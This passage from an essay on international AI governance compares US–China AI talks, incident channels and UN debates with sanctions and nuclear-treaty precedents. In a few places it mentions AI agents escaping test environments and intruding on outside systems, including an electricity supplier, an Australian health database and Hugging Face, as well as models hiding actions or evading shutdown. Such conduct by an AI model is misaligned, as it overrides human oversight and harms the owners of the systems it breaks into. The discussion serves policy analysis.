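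These penalties depended almost entirely on China, which accounted for about nine-tenths of North Korea's trade. China applied them for a time, and its reported imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018. But China never pressed hard enough to threaten the government's survival, because a collapse could have sent refugees across the Chinese border and brought American troops closer. North Korea tested six nuclear bombs in all and kept its arsenal, even though it was poor and isolated and the great powers had stayed united against it for more than a decade.

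Their unity ended in stages. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea over its missile tests. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on sanctions violations. Thirteen members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. By then Russia was firing North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, in breach of an arms embargo it had voted for. The sanctions remain legally binding, but the Council no longer has a panel to investigate violations. The United States and ten partners have set up their own monitoring group, which Russia does not recognise.

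### Iran

The Security Council acted against Iran before Iran had a bomb, whereas it punished North Korea after a nuclear explosion. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then found that Iran had broken its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia and China voted in 2006 to report Iran to the Council, and had supported four rounds of sanctions by 2010.

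The Council's action against Iran is the best precedent for stopping a dangerous project early. The Council did not have to act on speculation, which Castlereagh had refused to do, because an international body had found that Iran had broken an existing rule. Governments that wanted to stop a training run in State X would be in a much stronger position if State X had already accepted a limit and inspectors had found it in breach.

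In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on its uranium enrichment and to close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union joined the agreement. The United States had pushed hardest for sanctions, but it was the first power to abandon the common policy. It left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors were reporting that Iran had complied. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level needed for a weapon.

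The agreement's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions without a veto was seriously tested in 2025. In June Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In August Britain, France and Germany declared Iran in serious breach, which started a thirty-day countdown. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay but won only four of the Council's fifteen votes, and at the end of September the three European governments announced that the sanctions were back in force. Russia and China replied that the Europeans had broken the agreement themselves and skipped its dispute procedure, and that the sanctions therefore had no legal force.

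The voting rule prevented Russia and China from blocking the decision, but it could not make them carry it out. China's refusal mattered a great deal because it was the main buyer of Iranian oil. An AI treaty with the same voting rule could have the same problem if the penalty depended on a country that rejected it. In early 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, without the Council's authorization.

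### Weak targets and lasting unity

| Case | Purpose | Means | Who dissented | How long the powers stayed united |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naples, 1820–21 | Reverse a revolution | Austrian invasion | Britain; France stood aside | The five never agreed |
| Slave trade, 1815–67 | End the Atlantic trade | Searches, courts, naval force against Portugal and Brazil | France and the United States, over searches | Britain acted mostly alone |
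| China, 1963–64 | Prevent a nuclear bomb | None used; air strikes considered | The Soviet Union | Never united |
| Iraq, 1990–98 | Free Kuwait, then disarm Iraq | War, embargo, inspection | France, Russia and China from 1997 | About 7 years |
| North Korea, 2006–24 | End its nuclear programme | Trade sanctions | China and Russia from 2022 | About 15 years, with no new sanctions after 2017 |
| Iran, 2006–25 | Limit its nuclear programme | Sanctions, then a negotiated agreement | The United States from 2018; Russia and China in 2025 | About 12 years |

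Every state the powers actually coerced in these cases was much weaker than them. There are exceptions elsewhere. After Waterloo, the allies occupied part of France with 150,000 troops for three years and made it pay 700 million francs. France had been defeated but was still a great power. Castlereagh himself warned against treating that occupation as a precedent.

The Suez crisis of 1956 is a better counter-example. Britain and France invaded Egypt and vetoed the Security Council's attempts to stop them. The United States refused to support the falling pound until they withdrew, and the Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks. Both invaders were permanent members, and Britain already had nuclear weapons, yet their troops left by Christmas. The superpowers wanted the same result but did not work together, and President Eisenhower rejected a Soviet proposal for a joint force. American pressure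 worked mainly because Britain needed dollars. China and the United States also depend on each other for some goods, but neither needs the other's help to support its currency.

The claim that unity weakens as rivalry grows is less well supported. It fits North Korea, where the war in Ukraine led Russia to change its policy, and it partly fits Iran. It does not fit Iraq, because the Security Council split in 1997, when relations among the great powers were better than they had been for most of the century. The powers' differing aims and the harm the embargo caused explain that split better.

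Rival powers also jointly coerced other states during the Cold War. In May 1968, a few months before the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, the UN Security Council voted unanimously to ban nearly all trade with Rhodesia, where a white minority had seized power. The sanctions lasted until 1979, although Portugal and South Africa helped Rhodesia evade them and the United States bought its chrome for several years. In August 1977, a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and both governments, along with several European ones, put pressure on South Africa. South Africa closed the site but later built six nuclear bombs.

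Rhodesia and South Africa had little to offer the Soviet Union, and their racial policies made them embarrassing friends for the West. North Korea was in a similar position until Russia needed artillery shells. Whether joint pressure lasts may depend mainly on whether either rival wants something from the target. Growing rivalry is a separate cause, but it makes the rivals more likely to want something, since each looks for partners. On this view, the United States and China might keep up joint pressure on a State X that neither needed. A State X whose forbidden model was better than theirs would be much harder to isolate, because either power might prefer to acquire the model.

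There are too few cases to support more than a modest conclusion. The three Security Council cases involve the same five permanent members, and two of them ended during the same decline in relations, so they are not three independent tests. Governments also choose targets they expect to beat, and nobody has tried to organise joint sanctions or force against the United States, China or Russia with the other two taking part, so the record contains no failures of that kind. The record is good evidence that great powers avoid such attempts, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if two of them were frightened enough to make one. Successes may also be missing from the record, because a government that gives in to a private warning from two great powers has no reason to announce it.

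## What the great powers have agreed about AI

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of AI incidents. According to the American treasury secretary, their presidents also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government promised to admit inspectors or to punish anyone. The agreements are mostly rules of coexistence, meant to stop two rivals from going to war by mistake while leaving each free to run its own AI industry.

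### How an alert can prevent a war

Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American company and break into the computers of a Chinese electricity supplier. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American servers, but they can't tell whether anybody ordered it. If American officials call first, they can explain that the intrusion was an accident, which gives China a reason not to retaliate. They can also list the servers the agents are using, which helps China block them.

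The United States and the Soviet Union set up a teletype hotline in 1963, after a message from Khrushchev had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* off Egypt during the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to help it. Soviet officers tracking the aircraft might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

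An example with invented numbers shows how much a government can learn from whether it receives an alert. Of 100 serious intrusions, 50 are attacks and 50 are accidents. The country responsible reports 40 of the accidents in time. Attackers report 5 of their attacks as accidents, hoping to escape blame. Of the 45 alerts, 40 are for real accidents, so a government that receives an alert can be 89% sure that the intrusion is an accident. Of the 55 intrusions without an alert, 45 are attacks, so the lack of an alert raises the chance of an attack from 50% to 82%.

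A channel that usually works thus makes the remaining ten accidents more dangerous, because the victim expects a call and takes silence as a sign of guilt. With AI, the silence may only mean that the company has not noticed the escape or is still deciding whether to tell its own government. An alert channel between states therefore depends on domestic rules that make companies report incidents to their governments quickly.

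The message must also reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear attack. Sometimes the other side refuses to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

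Alerts help with the danger of war and with the early stages of a loss of control. They do not prevent a loss of control, and an alert about a system that nobody can stop would be of little use. If criminals stole a dangerous model, one government could warn another, but the criminals would still have it. A hotline also does not give either government a reason to develop AI more slowly.

### Correcting false beliefs and keeping humans in command

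Regular talks could do more about the race, because it depends partly on what each government believes about the other. If American officials wrongly think that China is months from a decisive breakthrough, they may cut safety testing to stay ahead, and China may react. In the talks, Chinese officials could try to correct that belief by explaining what their companies are doing and what their regulators require.

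But a government planning to race would give the same reassurance. In the higher-risk version of the game described earlier, a state that races loses 10 if its rival holds back and 25 if its rival races too. So whether or not a state plans to race, it wants its rival to hold back and will promise restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that in trust dilemmas generally, a promise that both honest and dishonest players would make carries little information. Around 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Soviet assurances could not have proved otherwise, but satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union was behind.

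Talks are more useful for exchanging facts that each side can check later, and for learning what the other would treat as an attack. Sharing methods for testing models could also reduce misuse and loss of control, because companies in both countries would be more likely to find a dangerous ability before releasing a model. But a government that learns a better test may still decide not to use it.

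Human control over weapons works by slowing down a crisis. If two automated defence systems respond to each other within seconds, a false reading can become an exchange of fire before any official hears of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A machine programmed to pass on every warning that met its criteria would have passed this one on.

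However, human involvement adds little if the person has no time to think. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at an aircraft that their system had classified as an enemy missile. They fired and killed two British airmen. A rule that a human must be "involved" would have allowed this. Even a strict rule about weapons would not address misuse by criminals, the race to build better models, or any loss of control that began in a company's data centre.

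### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, and *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes its results as modest. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include this statement.

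Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of a trade negotiation. China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under the mechanism they use for economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At those meetings, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, focused on setting up an incident channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

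The trade mechanism gave AI a place on the agenda and a senior official on each side with access to his president, but it also tied AI to tariffs. Missile treaties lasted partly because both governments kept them separate from other disputes, so a dialogue that began inside a trade negotiation may not last if trade relations worsen.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published their results on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical.

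| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | "established" to exchange views on risks and benefits | The two sides agree on its "establishment", for the same purpose |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not mean a system beyond human ability. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government was still writing "AI" the next day. The choice of name has no practical effect, but the discrepancy is a small reason to be cautious about relying on one side's account of what the other has accepted.

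The omissions are more serious. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not specify what would count as an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government's sentence on the channel gives an opening date.

By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems, and to announce in advance any missile test that would go beyond their own territory towards the other country. Officers therefore knew which events required them to notify the other side.

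The equivalent for AI is harder to write. A model that copies itself to a foreign computer would presumably count. It is less clear whether a company should report a model that tried to do so and failed, the theft of a model by criminals, or a test in which a model hid its actions. According to Stan, the American side had proposed an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats, but a government could easily decide that an embarrassing escape was not such a threat. Vague wording has some merit, because nobody can list every way an AI system might fail, and a strict list would give officials an excuse not to report anything missing from it. A short list of incidents that both sides must report, with freedom to report others, would avoid both problems.

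*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the two governments start before they have an emergency to discuss. The Norwegian rocket incident supports this recommendation, because officials who had practised with false alarms would have been more likely to find out that the launch notice had gone astray.

### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

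Bessent described the next stage in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models.

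That last detail usefully narrows the September wording. A government that reports only attacks it has suffered is making a complaint, which it could do through any embassy. When it reports its own companies' failures, it may give its rival new information, and it admits fault, perhaps to a country that will demand compensation or use the story against American or Chinese products abroad.

Exchanging testing practices would be a modest form of solidarism by consent. Officials would learn how the other country tests its models, but not whether a particular model had passed. Still, the two countries would need a common test before they could check each other's results. If American and Chinese laboratories measured a model's ability to evade shutdown in different ways, neither side could interpret the other's score.

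Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

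The first of these rules covers every military decision made with AI, including a ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile. The second covers only the start of a major operation, so a human could approve a campaign and a machine could then choose the individual strikes. Either rule would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The second would probably require little change, since few generals want software to decide when to start a war.

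In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua, 杨 and 王 write that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. They write that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for more cooperation. They do not mention military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel.

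Bessent may still be right. Official summaries of such meetings are selective, and China's government may have preferred not to discuss its armed forces in public. Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include weapons, but it doesn't bind China to Bessent's rule. Chinese officials could later deny accepting that rule without contradicting their own account. The Lima statement was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

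As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round of the dialogue took place. Officials may have met quietly, or the two sides may have treated the Shenzhen summit as the next exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the countries' overall relationship, which could give AI a more regular place in it. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

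### What else happened that week

On the day they met, Xi and Trump also agreed to a declaration with Vladimir Putin. The full text from Xinhua has four short points, none of which mentions AI. The three presidents promised to reform the United Nations to respond better to "global challenges", and to increase supplies of refined petroleum. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and agreed that their dialogue on nuclear risks would also cover preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

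The remaining point, on state consent and the limits of international courts, also calls for respect for the immunities of state officials. The presidents were thinking of the International Criminal Court, but the principle would also weaken an AI tribunal. If a minister ordered a forbidden training run, other states could hold the country responsible but not the minister. Under the declaration, the great powers should avoid war with one another and no outside body should judge them without their agreement, which is close to a summary of pluralism. The passage on nuclear proliferation adds great power management, since all three countries have the weapons they want to keep from others.

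The US Commerce Department's new controls on chips and remote access came three days before the summit. Bessent defended them in the interview where he announced the military understanding. He argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that requiring a human in major military operations had nothing to do with competition.

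He has a point, because two states can compete over chips and still agree not to let software start a war. The summit went ahead despite the new controls, which suggests that China also keeps the two subjects separate when it wants to. But such an agreement does not restrain the race that Bessent wants to win, and that race is the reason companies might release models before testing them properly.

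The four tests give a low score to all of this.

| | Common purpose | Inspection | Judge the accused cannot block | Coercion of violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | Partly: both want to avoid misunderstandings and keep AI under human control | No: each side chooses what to report | No | No |
| Humans in military decisions | Only on Bessent's account | No | No | No |
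| Three-power declaration | On nuclear risks, not AI | No | No: stresses consent and warns courts | No |

China and the United States appear to share some common purpose. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, and Bessent wants human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". Both statements are close to the narrow rule that seemed most likely to attract agreement between governments with different values. But neither government has named anything companies do that it would prohibit to maintain that control. Governments may agree on a phrase but disagree about what it permits, as the great powers discovered over Libya.

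### First steps or a ceiling

Optimists expect these agreements to lead to verification. The Soviet-American hotline opened in 1963, the first treaty limiting long-range missiles followed in 1972, and inspectors were visiting missile sites by 1988. One step might plausibly lead to another because a government that receives an alert will want evidence that the incident was an accident, such as records of what the AI system did and who instructed it. If the two sides agreed in advance on which records to keep and how to show them, they would have built part of an inspection system. Shared tests could become another part.

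But the hotline did not cause the later treaties, which took another 25 years. Other agreements of the same kind never led to broader ones. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent collisions and dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Their officers met every year to review incidents, even when relations were bad, yet the agreement did not lead to limits on the size of either navy. The United States and China set up a presidential hotline in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008, but neither led to inspections. The record so far favours the view that such channels are the most these two countries will agree to.

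American officials have also said they want to limit international cooperation on AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote in September that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The Straits Times reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. ChinaTechNews' *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026) reports that he told leaders in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of the technology.

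These statements reject a world regulator, but even the three-power declaration would allow a treaty under which two countries inspect each other, because such a treaty rests entirely on state consent. Ronald Reagan disliked international bodies and still signed the treaty that put Soviet inspectors in Utah. For now, the agreements do seem to rule out a judge that could rule against the United States or China, and penalties imposed on either without its agreement, since both would contradict what their presidents have just signed. Neither government has publicly asked the other for mutual inspection.

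A serious incident could change this quickly. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the convention on nuclear accidents came five months after Chernobyl. But fear does not always lead rivals to talk. When the Chinese balloon appeared over Montana in 2023, the US secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing that was meant to improve communication. The two governments would be more likely to talk after an AI system escaped if they had already decided who would call whom and what the caller had to disclose.

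## Who decides for the states outside an agreement

On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent made by OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two days later, the United States announced its incident channel with China. Like most states, Australia builds no frontier models and has no place in that channel. If the United States and China go beyond sharing alerts and agree on limits, they will probably want other countries to observe those limits too, and those countries will ask what right the two have to decide for them.

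### What Bull thought great powers owed

In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull defined a great power as a strong state whose special rights and duties other states recognise and its own leaders accept. It has the right to help settle any question that affects the peace of the whole system, and the duty to adjust its policies to that responsibility. By this definition Nazi Germany, though strong, was not properly a great power.

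Great powers owe some of these duties to one another, namely to preserve the balance of power, control crises and limit their wars. They also use their superiority over other states by dominating their own neighbourhoods, respecting one another's spheres of influence or acting jointly. If Washington and Beijing together imposed AI limits on third countries, that would be joint action.

Bull gives mostly prudential reasons why weaker states might accept this. States are unequal whatever the law says, and a few strong ones that agree can prevent a general war that would ruin everyone. But he thought weaker states would accept it only if the great powers avoided breaking the rules too conspicuously, met some of the demands for just change, and gave regional powers a part in running things. In his 1980 essay "The Great Irresponsibles?", he judged that the United States and the Soviet Union were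 falling short.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best example of a rule that two rival great powers drafted for everyone. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put identical drafts before an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, with the article on inspections left blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Their text required other states to renounce nuclear weapons but mentioned disarmament by the great powers only in the preamble. Mexico and other states objected. The final treaty includes Article VI, in which every member promises to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no deadline.

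The treaty creates two classes of member. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire any, and accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five do not have to accept any inspection under the treaty, and each can veto an amendment. In return, the other members received the promise in Article VI and a right to civilian nuclear technology.

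Nearly every state eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many didn't want a bomb and were more worried that a neighbour might build one. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only partly responsible, since American alliances also gave countries such as Japan less reason to build a bomb. States also didn't always consent freely. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop work that could have led to weapons.

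The complaint that the five broke their promise is partly right. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But none of the five has disarmed, China is building more weapons, and no treaty now limits the American and Russian arsenals. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sued all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and the court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether anyone had kept the promise.

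The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was to last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. This gave weaker states some leverage, because they could threaten to let it lapse. They lost that leverage in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely in return for political commitments. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

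India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling it discriminatory, and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the United States persuaded the main nuclear suppliers to let India buy civilian reactors and fuel. India thus kept its nuclear weapons while obtaining much of what the treaty offers to states that give them up.

Other countries would be less likely to accept a similar bargain over AI, though this is an inference. A country can have nuclear power without nuclear weapons, but with AI the dangerous model and the profitable one may be the same. If only American and Chinese companies could train such models, other countries would have to rent access that the supplier could cut off. MIRI's draft treaty avoids part of this problem because its compute limits also bind the United States and China. The draft is unequal in who judges, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty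 sets unequal limits but is inspected by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a board of 35 states.

### Toleration at home, civilisation abroad

Edward Keene argued in *Beyond the Anarchical Society* (2002) that Bull had described only half of the order Europeans created. Within Europe, rulers learned to tolerate one another's religions and forms of government, and so respected one another's independence. Elsewhere, Europeans tried to promote what they called civilisation by dividing sovereignty. A local ruler might keep control of domestic affairs while a European power took over foreign policy, trade or the courts. Britain governed hundreds of Indian princely states in roughly this way. Keene finds support for the practice in Grotius, who thought sovereignty could be divided. Bull neglected this part of Grotius's thought.

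In Keene's account, the two orders merged after 1945. Former colonies gained the sovereignty that Europeans had reserved for themselves, but the promotion of civilisation continued in new forms, such as human rights and economic development. Toleration, which requires outsiders to leave a government alone, conflicts with promoting civilisation, which can be a reason to interfere.

States can use a good cause to dominate others. In 1890, seventeen governments signed an act in Brussels against the African slave trade. The remedies it recommended included extending colonial administration into the interior. Their host was Leopold II of Belgium, whose own colony in the Congo used forced labour on a vast scale.

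Keene's argument, though not about AI, suggests how to recognise a double standard. Suppose the United States and China tolerated each other's methods of controlling AI but required Brazil or Kenya to prove that it was "responsible" before it could run a large data centre. That would resemble the order Keene describes. A ban on training models that people cannot shut down would avoid this double standard, provided it applied in California and Hangzhou too. China has reason to understand the difference, because from the 1840s until 1943 British and American citizens there answered to their own countries' courts instead of Chinese ones.

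### The dispute at the United Nations

The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Just before the debate, Finland and Norway called for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a study of a possible international institution. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix 2026) reports that 22 leaders supported the appeal. Most were European, and neither the United States nor China joined them (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

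On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated this to the Security Council the next day. He had said much the same in New Delhi in February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also told the Council that Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* ("US official says they oppose a global control mechanism for 'super AI'").

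Kratsios stated the pluralist position almost perfectly, and the Australian case shows its flaw. Australia can legislate for companies that sell AI to Australians, but it can't regulate how a laboratory in California tests its agents. A ban on sales would not stop an agent from reaching an Australian database over the internet.

American policy also tries to influence other countries' choices about AI. A 2025 executive order is meant to spread American AI technology, standards and governance models worldwide, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments not to try to control every layer of the technology within their borders. He offered them "innovation sovereignty" instead, through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). A country that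 accepted the offer might get better AI sooner, but it would depend on the goodwill of whoever supplied the layers it did not control.

The heads of the American companies asked the Security Council for more than their government wanted. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI, it also reports, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that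 Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further and called for frontier AI to be licensed. Amodei's and Altman's requests amount to solidarism by consent, since nothing in them would compel a state that refused.

China took the opposite side from the United States, at least in public. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that countries should be free to choose their AI technology, and warned of powers seeking "digital hegemony" (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). China gives up little by taking this position while the United States blocks any binding system, and it has since signed the three-power declaration on state consent. Russia wanted each state to decide on controls for itself and any dialogue to proceed by consensus,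 according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Council meeting.

States without frontier AI disagreed among themselves. The table draws on the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected.

| Government | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Türkiye | The UN should adopt a convention on AI |
| Barbados | Every state should be able to shape the rules |
| South Africa | Africa should help write the rules and gain more from its minerals |
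| Pakistan | Slowing frontier AI deserves serious thought but must not become "a new form of gatekeeping" |
| India | Each nation has a right to develop its own models |
| Nigeria | Fear of AI should not cost Nigeria its technological future |
| Argentina | Governments should not regulate in advance |

Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping resembles the old complaint about the nuclear treaty. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo similarly said that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in creating (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)). But Nigeria and Argentina would probably use a greater say to loosen controls, while Türkiye would probably use it to tighten them. A worldwide vote could therefore produce weaker limits than a deal between the United States and China.

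All these governments take part or can be heard in two UN bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which António Guterres, the secretary-general, said would give "every country a seat at the table", according to a UN transcript. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. In September 2026 they published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. The second Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York in May 2027.

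Neither body can bind a government or inspect a company. The panel is still useful to a country like Barbados, which would otherwise have to learn about the risks from the companies and governments that create them. It could also help states agree on what they are trying to prevent, which is the first of the four tests. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said the UN was not in the driver's seat but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*).

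### Protection and exposure

Pluralists can argue that weak states should keep their sovereignty whatever the risks of AI. If two powers may enter any data centre they consider dangerous, every other country runs its computers only with their permission. That is domination even if the two powers use this right well, because a later government might abuse it. The right to refuse also gives poor countries something to bargain with. Congo, for example, has cobalt that the industry wants, and the states drafting a treaty would want its signature.

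But the same rule leaves these countries exposed. Because nobody may limit State X's training without its consent, State X can start a training run that could harm its neighbours without their consent, even though they are sovereign too. The neighbours can object on the grounds of cross-border harm, but that argument doesn't give them a way to stop the run.

Both claims are true, but the second is stronger for limits on frontier training. Pluralists usually defend sovereignty as protection for the weak, but here the states with the most to protect are the United States and China. Barbados would lose nothing today if the world banned training runs it could not afford. India might lose a lot, because it wants its own models and a permanent ban could keep it behind. Intrusive inspection would change the balance again, because it would affect universities and hospitals in countries that have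 never threatened anyone.

Compensation could reduce the exposure without giving outsiders a right of entry. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed. A similar rule for AI would have given Australia a claim for the cost of securing its database, but such a claim would be worthless after a catastrophe that left nobody able to pay.

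### Whether more members would help

More members would make enforcement more legitimate in one sense, because more of the governments subject to the rule would have agreed to it. But wider membership would not make an unequal rule fair. Nearly every state consented to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many still resent it.

Whether more members would make an agreement less workable depends largely on how they vote. The table shows how often a council would impose a justified penalty if each member independently had a 90% chance of supporting it.

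| Members | If each has a veto | If four-fifths must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 92% |
| 15 | 21% | 94% |
| 35 | 3% | 98% |

A larger council soon becomes useless if its members have vetoes, but does slightly better than a small one if they don't. Governments don't vote independently, however, and eight allies on the council of 35 could block every penalty. Still, large councils have made hard decisions. In February 2006 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Brazil, Egypt and India voted in favour alongside the great powers, which made it harder for Iran to present the case as a Western plot.

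However, a council can vote for a measure and still be unable to enforce it, as China showed when it refused to accept the restored sanctions on Iran. The United States and China might also refuse to join a council that could outvote them, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Wider membership would do most to reassure Barbados or Pakistan, but it could keep out the two countries whose AI they fear. Pakistan wants the veto abolished or severely restricted, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for abolition or severe restrictions on UNSC veto power* (2026), but each of the five permanent members can block that too.

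The need for speed and secrecy also favours small groups of states. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* describes a Security Council whose membership still reflects 1945 and whose methods are slower than the technology. If an AI system is spreading across the internet, there is no time for 190 governments to vote. A company's training code is also more likely to leak if more governments see it.

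These problems arise more at some stages than at others. All states could help write the rule, and a council without vetoes could judge violations. A small international staff could carry out inspections and report only what the council needed to know. Wider participation in writing the rule might improve enforcement, because a company that wants to avoid strict limits needs a country willing to host it, and a government that helped write those limits would find it harder to host such a company.

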